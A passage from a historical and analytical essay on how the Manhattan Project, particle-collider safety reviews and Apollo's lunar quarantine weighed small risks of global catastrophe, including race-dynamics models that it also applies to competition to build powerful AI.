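The scientists knew that a successful test would produce fallout, the radioactive debris that drops from the cloud after a nuclear explosion. They prepared for it much more formally than for ignition. In May they had blown up about 100 tons of TNT containing a radioactive liquid to see where the liquid would go. About 98% of it rose into the sky. The Army stationed 144 soldiers with 140 vehicles nearby to evacuate residents, and had a cover story ready about exploding gas shells.

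About three weeks before Trinity, Oppenheimer wrote that "even the most extreme assumptions" showed that no community would receive a serious dose, which is a bounding argument like the one in LA-602. He also gave a stronger opinion, which proved wrong, that nobody outside the controlled area would be "measurably exposed".

Unlike ignition, fallout had numerical limits. Three of the project's doctors met at the base camp on 14 July, two days before the test, and set them in roentgens, the unit then used for radiation. They allowed a person up to 75 roentgens over two weeks. Carr gives today's limit for American nuclear workers as about 5 a year. The doctors also raised the limit for evacuating an area to a peak of 15 roentgens an hour. Only the physicist Joseph Hoffman could order an evacuation.

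Three hours after the explosion, a monitor measured 20 roentgens an hour in a canyon about twenty miles northeast of the tower. Hoffman recorded 15 at another spot. He ordered no evacuation, on the grounds that the high readings were in uninhabited country.

A couple named Ratliff and their young grandson lived about a mile from the canyon. Officials had tried to map every household in the area but missed theirs, and found the family only the day after the test. By then radiation levels had dropped, and two of the doctors, one of them Louis Hempelmann, decided to leave the family where they were. Rain on the evening of the test had probably carried fallout into their drinking water. Hempelmann later estimated that the family received 49.4 roentgens over six weeks, about ten times what a nuclear worker may now receive in a year. The family's dogs developed raw, bleeding feet, and the government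 bought 75 damaged cattle from two ranches.

The monitoring went badly in places. The headquarters in Albuquerque failed to direct the teams, and at Bingham, a hamlet near the worst fallout, a member of Hoffman's group told monitors they were wasting their time. Decades later, Hempelmann said, "We were just damn lucky." Researchers at the National Cancer Institute concluded in 2020 that the doses were too uncertain for any firm estimate of how many cancers the test caused.

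Carr judges the safety work more kindly, and finds it impressive given how little anyone knew about radiation. Parts of it were, such as measuring doses, assigning people to particular families and delaying the test because of the rain. But the project's own staff set the limits two days before the deadline, and the people who would receive the doses had no say in them. If those people had been evacuated, Groves's officers would have lied to them about the reason.

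The project also expected to answer for fallout in court. At the request of its claims officer, Hempelmann told Hoffman's team to keep signed, handwritten notes as evidence, and warned Hoffman that he would be the chief witness. Possible lawsuits gave the staff a reason to document the fallout risk, but not the risk of igniting the atmosphere, because nobody would have been left to sue.

### Did the project need a threshold?

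Bethe's 1976 reply implies that Los Alamos did not set a limit on the probability of atmospheric ignition. Such a limit makes sense for fallout, because where it lands depends on the wind. But nitrogen at a given temperature and density either sustains a reaction or doesn't, whatever the weather, so a probability limit is unnecessary if physics rules out ignition.

Bethe's 1946 article shows how strong that case was. He estimated that the air or water around a bomb would reach about a million degrees, compared with 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star, where the most important reactions still take millions of years. The known laws of nuclear physics covered such energies well. Even if the strongest possible resonance made the nuclei react more readily, the result would fall "many powers of 10" short of a chain reaction. With a margin that large, any reasonable risk threshold would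 have allowed the test.

This is a good defence of the decision, but it doesn't make probability irrelevant. Bethe was talking about nature. If Groves or Truman had asked, they would also have needed to know how far to trust Bethe, and a probability is a sensible way to express that. Patients likewise ask how sure a doctor is that a lump is harmless, even though the doctor isn't saying that it's a matter of chance.

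Ellsberg took the opposite view from Bethe, arguing in *The Doomsday Machine* that most accounts wrongly describe the danger as disproved well before the test. Wellerstein does not accept the whole argument but thinks Ellsberg shows that the idea was harder to dismiss at the time than Bethe later suggested. Future and Cosmos goes further, arguing that the scientists should have refused to finish the bomb because only a test could have given them real confidence. That standard is too strict. It would forbid any first experiment for which someone could imagine a catastrophe, however good the reasons for ruling it out, and scientists could meet the standard only by running the experiment it forbids.

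A better test of the procedure is a case with less favorable physics. Suppose the bomb could have heated a large volume of air to the worst temperature considered in LA-602. The theorists would then have had a safety factor of 1.6 that depended on a cross section nobody had measured. Inverse Compton cooling gave them a second argument, but they admitted in LA-602 that it might not cover every way the air could burn. Compton's condition of a firm and reliable conclusion would probably have required them to stop and measure the cross section. But Compton was no longer in charge of the bomb, no one had made his condition an order, and Groves had a deadline to meet.

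Oppenheimer's train journey suggests that he would have acted on a clear danger. When he believed the threat was real, he told his superior at once, without waiting to be asked. A doubtful danger would have been harder to handle. Fallout was one, and the project's leaders set their limits late, shifted the test by ninety minutes and hoped for the best. They would presumably have been more careful with the whole world at stake, but nothing in their procedures required it. The evidence therefore better fits the second reading, that the procedure had no standard of its own and the physics prevented a disaster, though the first is right about why no one came to harm from burning air.

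Numbers alone would not have fixed this, since the project had numbers for fallout. It needed an outside reviewer with the authority to delay the test until the argument satisfied him. Bethe came close to recommending this in 1946, when he wrote that a "detailed consideration" would be "absolutely essential" before any test of an improved bomb. Wellerstein reports that Teller did something similar in 1951, asking the physicist Gregory Breit and his group to work out the ignition problem again from first principles before the first full-scale hydrogen-bomb test. Breit had some familiarity with the subject, having coordinated the early bomb research until Oppenheimer took over in 1942, but he had no part in LA-602. His group found some better ways to approach the problem and reached essentially the same answer.

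## How should a race with an enemy change the risk a project accepts?

For most of the war, Manhattan Project scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Pausing to check the remote danger of igniting the atmosphere might have given Hitler the weapon. Even so, according to Pearl Buck, in a passage that Inside Science reprints, Compton told her that it would be better to live as slaves of the Nazis than to take a chance on "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The remark contradicts the limit of three in a million in the same article, but many people would endorse the rule it expresses, so the rule is worth examining whether or not Compton said it.

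### Compton's rule and a trade-off

Read literally, the rule forbids anything with a chance of ending humanity, whatever the enemy is doing. No physicist could have satisfied it, because even a convincing argument may contain a mistake. The rule also makes sense only if holding back removes the danger, which was doubtful in 1942. If an American bomb could ignite the nitrogen in the air, so could a German one. The Americans might have accepted Nazi rule only for a German test to ignite the atmosphere anyway.

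The alternative is to weigh the two dangers against each other and go ahead only if

chance of extinction × loss from extinction < fall in the chance of defeat × loss from defeat

Suppose that defeat would be a hundredth as bad as extinction, and that the bomb would cut the chance of defeat by 10 percentage points. The expected benefit of the bomb is then 0.1 × 0.01, or a thousandth of the loss from extinction, so the project may accept at most a 0.1% risk of extinction. In July 1945, a careful outsider could have put the risk of ignition below one in 10,000, which is a tenth of that limit. If the rival drops out and the bomb cuts the chance of defeat by only one in 10,000, the limit falls to one in a million.

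The same reasoning applies to a delay. If waiting six months to measure nitrogen fusion would have raised the chance of defeat by one percentage point, the delay was worthwhile only if it could be expected to reduce the chance of extinction by at least one in 10,000. Once Germany was out of the race, a much smaller reduction would have justified it.

A German bomb would also have affected the left-hand side. If there was an even chance that Germany would explode a similar bomb anyway, the Americans could have avoided only half the risk of ignition by holding back, and their limit would have doubled to 0.2%. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument is dangerous when both sides use it, because each can excuse its own test by pointing to the other's.

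The hardest number to choose is the ratio between the losses from defeat and extinction. If only the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 count, a defeat a hundredth as bad as extinction is equivalent to 23 million deaths. But if a thousand times as many people would have lived later, and their lives count equally, extinction becomes about a thousand times worse. If Nazi rule would have collapsed within a generation or two, the loss from defeat hardly changes, and the limit drops from 0.1% to about one in a million.

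Someone who expected a Nazi empire to last as long as humanity would count future generations on both sides, which brings the limit back to 0.1%. Someone who thinks that people who never come to exist have lost nothing would reach the same limit. Two people can disagree a thousandfold about the acceptable risk because their ethics differ, or only because they disagree about how long tyrannies last. Compton's rule is the extreme case, in which extinction is infinitely worse than defeat and the limit is zero.

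### What Germany was doing, and what the Allies knew

Germany was hardly racing to build a bomb. Its Army set a few dozen scientists to work on uranium in the first years of the war. The historian Mark Walker recounts that in late 1941, after the invasion of the Soviet Union had stalled, the Army decided the research could not affect the outcome of the war and passed it to a civilian research council. Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading physicist, spoke to military commanders and to Albert Speer, the armaments minister, on 4 June 1942 (American Institute of Physics, 1995). Heisenberg thought a bomb was possible in principle, but only after many years and at a cost Germany could not bear in wartime. Speer supported a small reactor instead.

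Germany had no large bomb effort in the three years before Trinity, though historians disagree about whether it gave up a bomb programme in 1942 or never had one. Walker considers the American and German work comparable until that summer. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, argue that nobody in Germany had worked out how a bomb would function. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, had done so in a few days in 1940. Heisenberg's description of a nuclear explosive took up half a page of a 42-page report on reactors. The German programme cost about 10 million marks, while the Manhattan Project cost 2 billion dollars.

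The Allies learned this slowly. Peierls read the German physics journals in the early years of the war and found no sign of a crash programme. In August 1942 he and his colleague Klaus Fuchs reported that recent German papers on the subject were mostly of minor importance, but Fuchs had already warned that one paper might be a "blind", published to mislead. When a German article in 1944 suggested that its authors were far behind, Oppenheimer cautioned that they might be feigning ignorance.

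Other evidence was more alarming. The Germans were accumulating heavy water, and according to The New York Review of Books, the only use anyone could think of for it was to produce a chain reaction in uranium. After an Allied raid on the Norwegian plant that made it, they had quickly rebuilt the plant (HistoryNet).

In the autumn of 1943 Groves created the Alsos Mission, a small unit that followed the Allied armies into Europe to find out how far Germany had got with an atomic bomb. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, examined papers his team had captured at the University of Strasbourg. By November 1944 he had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. The following April an American team reached Heisenberg's laboratory and found a small reactor that had never sustained a chain reaction.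 Germany surrendered in May, six months after Goudsmit's finding and about ten weeks before Trinity.

### Speer and the "glowing star"

Speer's memoirs suggest that the Germans had a version of the same fear. In a passage quoted by Inside Science, he recalled asking Heisenberg whether physicists could be completely certain of controlling a fission reaction, or whether it might continue unchecked. Heisenberg gave him no "final answer". Speer added that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought that the earth under his rule might become "a glowing star".

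Speer published this account in 1969, twenty-seven years after the event, and reported Heisenberg's words and Hitler's mood from memory. He had served a prison sentence for war crimes, so he had reason to care how readers saw him. By his own account, he asked about fission getting out of control and did not mention the atmosphere. Heisenberg may have been thinking of a reactor, or he may have been unwilling to promise a minister certainty about anything.

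The passage is also poor evidence that fear of a runaway reaction kept Germany from building a bomb. Klaus Gottstein, who knew Heisenberg and defends him, attributes the decision not to build one to expense and time, and Walker's account of the Army's withdrawal is consistent with this.

If Speer's memory was roughly right, leaders on both sides had heard that a nuclear reaction might destroy the world, and neither side could ask the other's physicists about it. Had Konopinski found that the air would burn, following Compton's rule and giving up the American bomb would not have been enough to prevent the disaster. The Allies would also have needed to show Heisenberg the calculation and persuade him that it was not a trick.

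### Why Rotblat left and most others stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos from Britain, joined the project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. *Joseph Rotblat*, a biographical study, quotes him as saying that he doubted from the beginning whether he was justified in being there, but could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. In *Rotblat Account*, an excerpt from a later essay, he recalls hearing Groves say over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. He was shocked, because the Soviet Union was then an ally and was losing thousands of people a day fighting Germany.

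Rotblat also inferred that the Germans were unlikely to build a bomb first, because the Americans were taking so long even with all their resources. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave.

The laboratory's intelligence chief responded with a dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed the evidence was false, and the chief conceded the dossier was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. His colleagues heard that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, apparently the only scientist to leave Los Alamos for the reason he was forbidden to give.

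Rotblat talked with colleagues before he left and long afterwards, and concluded that the most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He believed most were content to let someone else decide how their work would be used. This is one man's judgement of colleagues who had made the opposite choice, but the CERN Courier also reports that few people at the laboratory questioned whether to continue. Popp and colleagues think the project had become so large and expensive by 1944 that stopping was out of the question.

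In an interview published by the National Security Archive, Rotblat described a gradual shift in the bomb's purpose, from serving as a deterrent to finishing the war quickly. Everyone at Los Alamos knew that Japan lacked the resources to build one. Since an American defeat was no longer the danger, the project's risk has to be weighed against the lives that an earlier peace would save.

This new reason could have justified a surprisingly large risk. Someone who expected the bomb to save a million lives, and counted only people then alive, could have accepted a chance of extinction of up to one in 2,300, or about 0.04%, nearly half the limit in the German example. Including future people, at a thousand times the number then alive, cuts the limit to less than one in 2 million. Unlike in the German example, nobody could restore the higher limit by arguing that an enemy victory would last for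 ever.

The theorists at Los Alamos believed that ignition was impossible, so they had no reason to reconsider whether the race justified the risk when Germany dropped out. A project that accepted a real risk because of a rival would have to reconsider it if the rival dropped out. Rotblat's experience suggests this would be hard, because by then the staff at Los Alamos had other reasons to continue.

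### How a race makes both sides less careful

The trade-off treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but a rival responds to what the project does. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this mathematically for teams competing to build the first powerful AI, although the model could also describe other dangerous technologies that greatly reward whoever finishes first.

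Each team's capability is a number drawn at random between 0 and some maximum. The team then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

In the model, each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If the disaster is extinction, a team that thinks defeat is a hundredth as bad has an enmity of 0.01. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own choice.

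Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, and one is ahead by 0.3. If the leader took full precautions, the other team could win by choosing a safety level just below 0.7. It would prefer that gamble to losing, which it values at zero. To prevent this, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.3, where the other team could not win even with no precautions. The leader still wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.01, a lead of only 0.01 would let it take full precautions.

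Armstrong and colleagues also asked how the danger depends on what the teams know. For two teams, their formulas give the following chances of disaster. A maximum capability of 2 means a team's lead can be up to twice what it could gain by abandoning all precautions.

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Teams know neither capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
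| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the model, the risk is lowest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind has less to gain by taking risks. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks, so the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, a strong leader also takes risks if its rival is close behind. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous than private knowledge in the first two rows, but it is safer in the third, where capability counts for less and enmity is moderate. Adding teams usually increases the risk. With five teams instead of two, the 0% in the first row becomes 60%.

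In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck and found that knowing a rival's progress makes the race more dangerous only when a small lead strongly affects who wins. In their main example, the threshold is where a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65% chance of winning. If luck matters more than that, a team gains little by cutting its precautions to overtake a close rival, and knowing the rival's progress makes the race safer.

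The side that is behind may still be dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that when the two sides are only moderately hostile, the weaker one does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. When they are highly hostile, a wider gap between them increases the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the result.

These models fit the atmosphere question imperfectly because they all assume that a team can make its project safer through effort. No precaution at Trinity could have changed whether nitrogen burns. More time would only have improved the physicists' knowledge of the risk, which helps if the project is willing to stop. Emery-Xu and colleagues still use ignition as an example, writing that Teller privately urged the government to delay and stayed worried until after the test. But Bethe remembered Teller dropping the idea of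 ignition quickly in 1942, so the episode is weak evidence that a race made the physicists careless.

### Racing against nobody

A project can also be mistaken in believing that it is in a race. In 2022 Haydn Belfield, who works on AI policy, argued that the Manhattan Project was one of two great American "sprints" against an opponent who was not racing. The other came after 1957, when American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range nuclear missiles. By 1961 analysts had found four, against about forty American ones. Belfield argues that in both cases able and well-meaning experts mainly made a dangerous technology arrive sooner, perhaps a decade sooner for the atomic bomb. He fears that AI researchers will make the same mistake, and advises them to check that a rival is really racing before they join in. He also warns that secrecy can prolong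 a mistaken belief that a rival is racing.

Belfield lists Heisenberg's failure to rule out igniting the atmosphere among the reasons for Germany's decision, which relies too heavily on Speer. His two cases also do not show that governments usually overestimate their rivals, and he has said that he meant to offer a cautionary tale, not a general pattern. He acknowledges that the United States expected the Soviet Union to need ten years to build an atomic bomb, and it took four.

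Nobody in Washington or London could safely have assumed in 1942 that Germany had stopped working on a bomb. Scientists in Germany had discovered fission, Heisenberg was one of the best physicists alive, and silence from Berlin would have looked the same whether the Germans had given up or were hiding a programme. The fear had some basis even in hindsight, since Popp and colleagues think Germany might have made a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a determined effort by about mid-1940. Belfield grants that the scientists were arguably right to join the project, given what they knew.

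This argument supports starting the project more strongly than it supports accepting the same level of risk until 1945. Suppose the bomb would have cut the chance of defeat by 20 percentage points, but only if Germany was building one too. At even odds of a German programme, the average reduction in the chance of defeat is 10 points, and the limit is the original 0.1%. If Goudsmit's findings reduced those odds to one in a thousand, the limit fell to two in a million.

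Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information is not a reason to avoid looking for such evidence. In their model, a leader cuts corners when it learns that a rival is close, but it can slow down when it learns that the rival is far behind. Groves had evidence by the end of 1944 that Germany was far behind, but he kept to his schedule.

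## How have later large projects judged small chances of catastrophe?

Particle physicists and NASA have both had to ask whether a project of theirs could destroy life on Earth. The physicists asked this about colliders, machines that smash atomic particles together at almost the speed of light, and NASA asked it about microbes that astronauts might bring back from the Moon. Because both did so in peacetime, their experience helps to show which weaknesses at Los Alamos came from the war and which are common when a large project judges its own dangers.

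### A letter about black holes

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which fires gold nuclei at each other. A reader named Wagner wrote to *Scientific American*, worried that it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but he mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that the collisions would produce strangelets, lumps of a new form of matter. He thought a disaster implausible, but the press took up the idea. Johnson points out in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that Wilczek had started a new fear while trying to calm another.

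Brookhaven asked Wilczek and three other physicists, Robert Jaffe and Wit Busza of MIT and Jack Sandweiss of Yale, to review the dangers. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* considered black holes, strangelets and the possibility that a collision could tip empty space into a more stable state. That change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

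Strangelets took up most of their attention. Ordinary nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet would also contain strange quarks, and some theorists think such a mixture could be more stable than ordinary matter. The danger depends on its electric charge. A positive strangelet would repel nuclei, just as nitrogen nuclei repel each other, and would be harmless, but a negative one would attract nuclei and absorb them. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes how a negative strangelet might grow, sink to the centre of the Earth and consume the planet, leaving a ball about 100 metres in radius.

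Jaffe and colleagues argued that this required four things at once, all unlikely according to theory. Strange matter had to be stable in bulk, small pieces of it had to last long enough to do harm, gold collisions had to be able to make such pieces, and the most stable form of strange matter had to be negatively charged. But physicists can't calculate the behaviour of many quarks exactly, so the panel also looked for evidence that depended less on theory.

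### Natural collisions as a safety test

Cosmic rays, which are fast nuclei from space, constantly strike other matter in collisions like those in a collider. If such collisions could destroy a planet, astronomers should see the results. This argument suits colliders better than it suited the bomb, because a collider makes nuclei collide one pair at a time, as cosmic rays do, whereas the fear in 1942 was about a large volume of hot air.

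To calculate an upper limit on the risk that RHIC would cause empty space to collapse, Jaffe and colleagues used a 1983 estimate that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had already happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC would make about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years. They divided the second number by the first and got 2 × 10⁻³⁶. The chance of a mistake in the argument is far larger than that, as it is for any risk figure this small.

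To assess the risk from strangelets, they used the Moon as evidence, because it has no atmosphere to stop cosmic rays. It has survived some 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei in cosmic rays and iron on its surface, at energies like those of an older Brookhaven accelerator.

Dar and colleagues noticed a gap in this argument. RHIC's two beams have equal energy and meet head on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would move at nearly the speed of light and would probably break up when it hit another nucleus. The Moon could therefore have survived such collisions even if similar ones at RHIC would be catastrophic.

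To close the gap, Dar and colleagues considered rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. A slow strangelet made this way would drift in the gas between the stars until the gas formed a new star, then consume that star in an explosion much like a supernova. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and they would have noticed if strangelets raised that number by half. Dar and colleagues therefore calculated that the chance of making a dangerous strangelet must be below 10⁻¹⁹ per gold collision. At 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the risk was below one in 500 million a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over RHIC's planned ten years.

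This argument also has a gap, because a strangelet that decayed after a small fraction of a second would never reach a star but might last long enough to start a disaster on Long Island. Kent examined such gaps in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), and Jaffe and colleagues accepted that sufficiently unlikely assumptions could defeat both the Moon and supernova arguments.

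### Kent's objection to the numbers

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, also objected to how the physicists had described their limits. Dar and colleagues had concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent pointed out that if the yearly risk were as high as their limit of one in 500 million, the Earth would probably be destroyed within that time.

The Brookhaven panel had made a worse mistake. On its more pessimistic assumptions about strangelets, the Moon's survival showed only that the risk over ten years was below about one in 10,000. The first version of the panel's paper called this "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people alive, a risk of one in 10,000 means an expected loss of 600,000 lives. That risk is also about thirty times the limit that Pearl Buck attributed to Compton.

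Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, later offered a guess at how four able physicists came to write this. If RHIC were nearly certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving them all would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or practically zero. The Moon's survival therefore sounds very reassuring. But if the risk at RHIC were one in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of escaping. Its survival rules out near-certain disaster but is very weak evidence against a one-in-10,000 risk.

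After Kent complained, the panel removed the reassuring descriptions. It also refined the calculation, which lowered the weakest limit to one in 100,000. A risk at that limit would still mean an expected 60,000 deaths. In the revised paper, the panel did not attempt to set an acceptable level of risk and based its case for safety on theory.

Kent proposed a standard based on British nuclear waste policy, which did not accept a risk above one in a million a year of an accident that would typically kill about five people. If a death in a global catastrophe counts at least as much, the acceptable risk of killing everyone is at most about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting future generations too, he put the limit at 10⁻²² a year. The upper bound on the risk derived from supernovae was about two million times higher than even the first of these limits.

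Álvaro De Rújula, one of Dar's co-authors, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Others at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by pointing out that everyone dies eventually. He conceded more to the objection that he had ignored the benefits of physics, which might one day save many lives. But he doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, the expected number of deaths at Dar and colleagues' upper bound on the probability.

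In his arithmetic, Kent openly treats an upper limit on the risk as if it were the actual risk, which may well be zero. He argued, correctly, that a limit is reassuring by itself only if people would accept a risk of that size. He did not dispute the theoretical case, so the position after his criticism was similar to the one in 1945, with experts saying that established physics ruled the disaster out and nobody able to put a reliable number on how far to trust them.

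Kent thought that more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments could have greatly lowered the upper limits on the risk at Brookhaven. Groves could cite the war as a reason not to wait for such work, whereas a delay at Brookhaven would have meant some lost time and money, and later results for physicists.

### Why our own survival is weak evidence

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that Earth's survival through more than four billion years of cosmic-ray strikes is flawed evidence that such strikes cannot destroy it. As with the record of safe bomb tests, nobody would be left to record a failure. Even if cosmic accidents sterilized a typical region of space every 10,000 years, anyone alive to consider the risk would be on one of the few planets that had survived.

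The other planets are better evidence, because people could have survived the loss of Mars and noticed it. None of them has turned into a black hole or a ball of strange matter. This evidence doesn't apply to a collapse of empty space, which would travel at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming.

Tegmark and Bostrom therefore tried to use the Earth's age to set an upper limit on the risk. If regions of space were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before destruction had become likely. The Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late. From this they calculated that such catastrophes strike a given place at most about once in a billion years. They read the Brookhaven review as showing that natural collisions outnumber those in accelerators by at least a thousand to one, so they put the yearly risk from accelerators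 below 10⁻¹², which they called "reassuringly small".

In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent disputed all three steps. If catastrophes happen at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely to survive its next few billion years as one that formed early, so we can't infer the rate from the Earth's age. The calculation works only for catastrophes that would have ruined the region even before the Earth existed, such as a collapse of empty space, and not for strangelets or asteroids. Kent added that under the Brookhaven panel's most cautious assumptions, the factor of a thousand falls to ten, and that a man-made risk of 10⁻¹² is still a thousand times his own limit.

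His objection damages the new limit and leaves the warning about survivors intact.

### The Large Hadron Collider

The same fears returned with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's more powerful machine near Geneva. CERN produced safety reports in 2003 and 2008. By then, as Johnson notes in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory had undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's confident dismissal of black holes in 1999. Calculations within the accepted theory would not have exposed this kind of mistake.

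CERN's second report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), has an argument that does not depend on those assumptions. If the LHC could make stable black holes, cosmic rays would have made them too. Those black holes would either have destroyed bodies that astronomers can still see, or grow too slowly to cause harm before the solar system's natural end. The reviewers also had data from RHIC, an earlier collider, which strengthened the case against strangelets, whereas the builders of the first atomic bomb had no earlier bomb to provide such evidence.

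### Quarantine for the Moon

NASA faced the danger of "back contamination", the arrival on Earth of living things from another world. The biologist Joshua Lederberg raised the general problem in the 1950s. In 1962 the astronomer Carl Sagan warned of a remote possibility that astronauts would bring back organisms capable of destroying life on Earth. Most scientists thought that nothing lived on the Moon, but according to Prologue Magazine, published by the US National Archives, no politician was willing to take even a remote risk in public.

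A conference of biologists, doctors and government agencies recommended in 1964 that NASA isolate everything that came back, "no matter how slight the possibility of life might appear to be". *When Biospheres Collide* (Meltzer 2011), a history that NASA published, describes how reluctantly the agency complied. The Public Health Service, which had legal authority over quarantine, told NASA in 1965 that it would not let the astronauts into the country if NASA handled them like earlier crews.

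NASA built the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston. The astronauts would stay in isolation for 21 days after their exposure to the Moon. Technicians would handle the rocks through gloves fixed in the walls of sealed cabinets, and would not release the rocks until tests on mice, quail, oysters and 33 kinds of plant had shown no harm. NASA set up an Interagency Committee on Back Contamination to advise it. David Sencer, who ran the government's Communicable Disease Center, chaired the committee, and NASA staff filled about half the places.

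This arrangement gave outsiders much more power than anyone outside Los Alamos had over the Trinity test, but they soon gave most of it up. In August 1967 the regulators promised to take no action affecting the lunar programme unless the agencies on the committee unanimously recommended it. NASA was one of those agencies, so it could now veto any such action. In return, NASA promised to consult the committee before doing anything that might weaken containment, unless a mission's safety required it.

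### Opening the hatch

The committee wanted the recovery ship to lift the capsule out of the Pacific with the astronauts still sealed inside. NASA objected that the cabin would become dangerously hot without fresh air, and that the lift itself was risky. In eight-foot swells the load could reach 44,000 pounds, but the ship's cranes had a limit of 32,000. Filtering the air vents might have been a compromise, but a filter that stopped 99.9% of bacteria would have cut the airflow by about 83%. A fan powerful enough to make up for this would have added some 470 pounds.

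The committee accepted unfiltered vents in 1966, asked again for a filter in February 1968, and yielded again in 1969. Wolf Vishniac, who represented the National Academy of Sciences, suggested that swimmers could fit a filter from outside. NASA refused, partly because this would endanger the swimmers. Vishniac complained that Apollo was "moving at a pace" the committee could not stop. Sencer told NASA's administrator that opening the capsule at sea violated the idea of containment, but then agreed to it. Meltzer suggests Sencer may not have wanted to be remembered as the man who kept America from meeting President Kennedy's goal of reaching the Moon in the 1960s.

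On 24 July 1969 a swimmer opened the hatch, threw in three isolation suits and closed it until the crew had put them on. The capsule had already been venting air. When the astronauts took off the suits aboard the ship, they found salt water inside, so the suits had probably leaked.

The laboratory was barely ready for the astronauts. A rehearsal that spring had revealed faulty sterilizers and gloves that kept developing holes. NASA certified its own repairs without another inspection by the committee, and officials signed the last certificate less than 24 hours before splashdown. A week later a glove burst, air rushed in over most of the samples, and two technicians had to go into quarantine. NASA had also decided that anyone who became too ill for the laboratory to treat would go to an ordinary hospital, even though a lunar infection might be the cause.

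Meltzer concludes that when NASA had to choose between guarding against a very unlikely global disaster and a more likely injury to three astronauts, it consistently protected the astronauts. He quotes a recovery engineer who thought the agency did this because it did not believe in the global danger.

If lifting the sealed capsule had a 1% chance of killing all three men, the expected loss was 0.03 lives. With about 3.6 billion people alive in 1969, a one in 120 billion chance of killing everybody would have had the same expected loss. Nobody knew enough about the Moon to be confident that the risk was below that. Keeping the hatch shut would have closed only one of several leaks and so removed only part of any danger, which is a better defence of NASA's decision at sea than of the quarantine as a whole.

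The Georgetown University historian Dagomar Degroot studied these decisions in a 2023 article in the journal *Isis*. Scoles reports in *Cosmic luck* that Degroot found officials knew the quarantine would probably fail if the Moon did harbour microbes, and exaggerated its safety to the public. Degroot concludes, as quoted by IFLScience, that the quarantine "looked like a success only because it was not needed". NASA's planetary protection officer had earlier taken a more favourable view in the foreword to Meltzer's book, writing that the public could be proud of how openly and responsibly the agency had behaved. The burst glove and late certificate that Meltzer documents fit Degroot's view better.

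NASA ended the quarantine in 1971, after three landings had produced no sign of life. Quarantine is a practical question again because the agency plans to land astronauts on the Moon in 2028 and hopes to go on to Mars. EarthSky (2026) reports that researchers writing in the journal *Ambio* have proposed a quarantine facility on the Moon, where a leak would not reach the Earth.

### How the cases compare

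| | Los Alamos | Colliders | Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the concern? | Teller, inside the project | For RHIC, a magazine reader, then Wilczek | Outside scientists, including Lederberg and Sagan |
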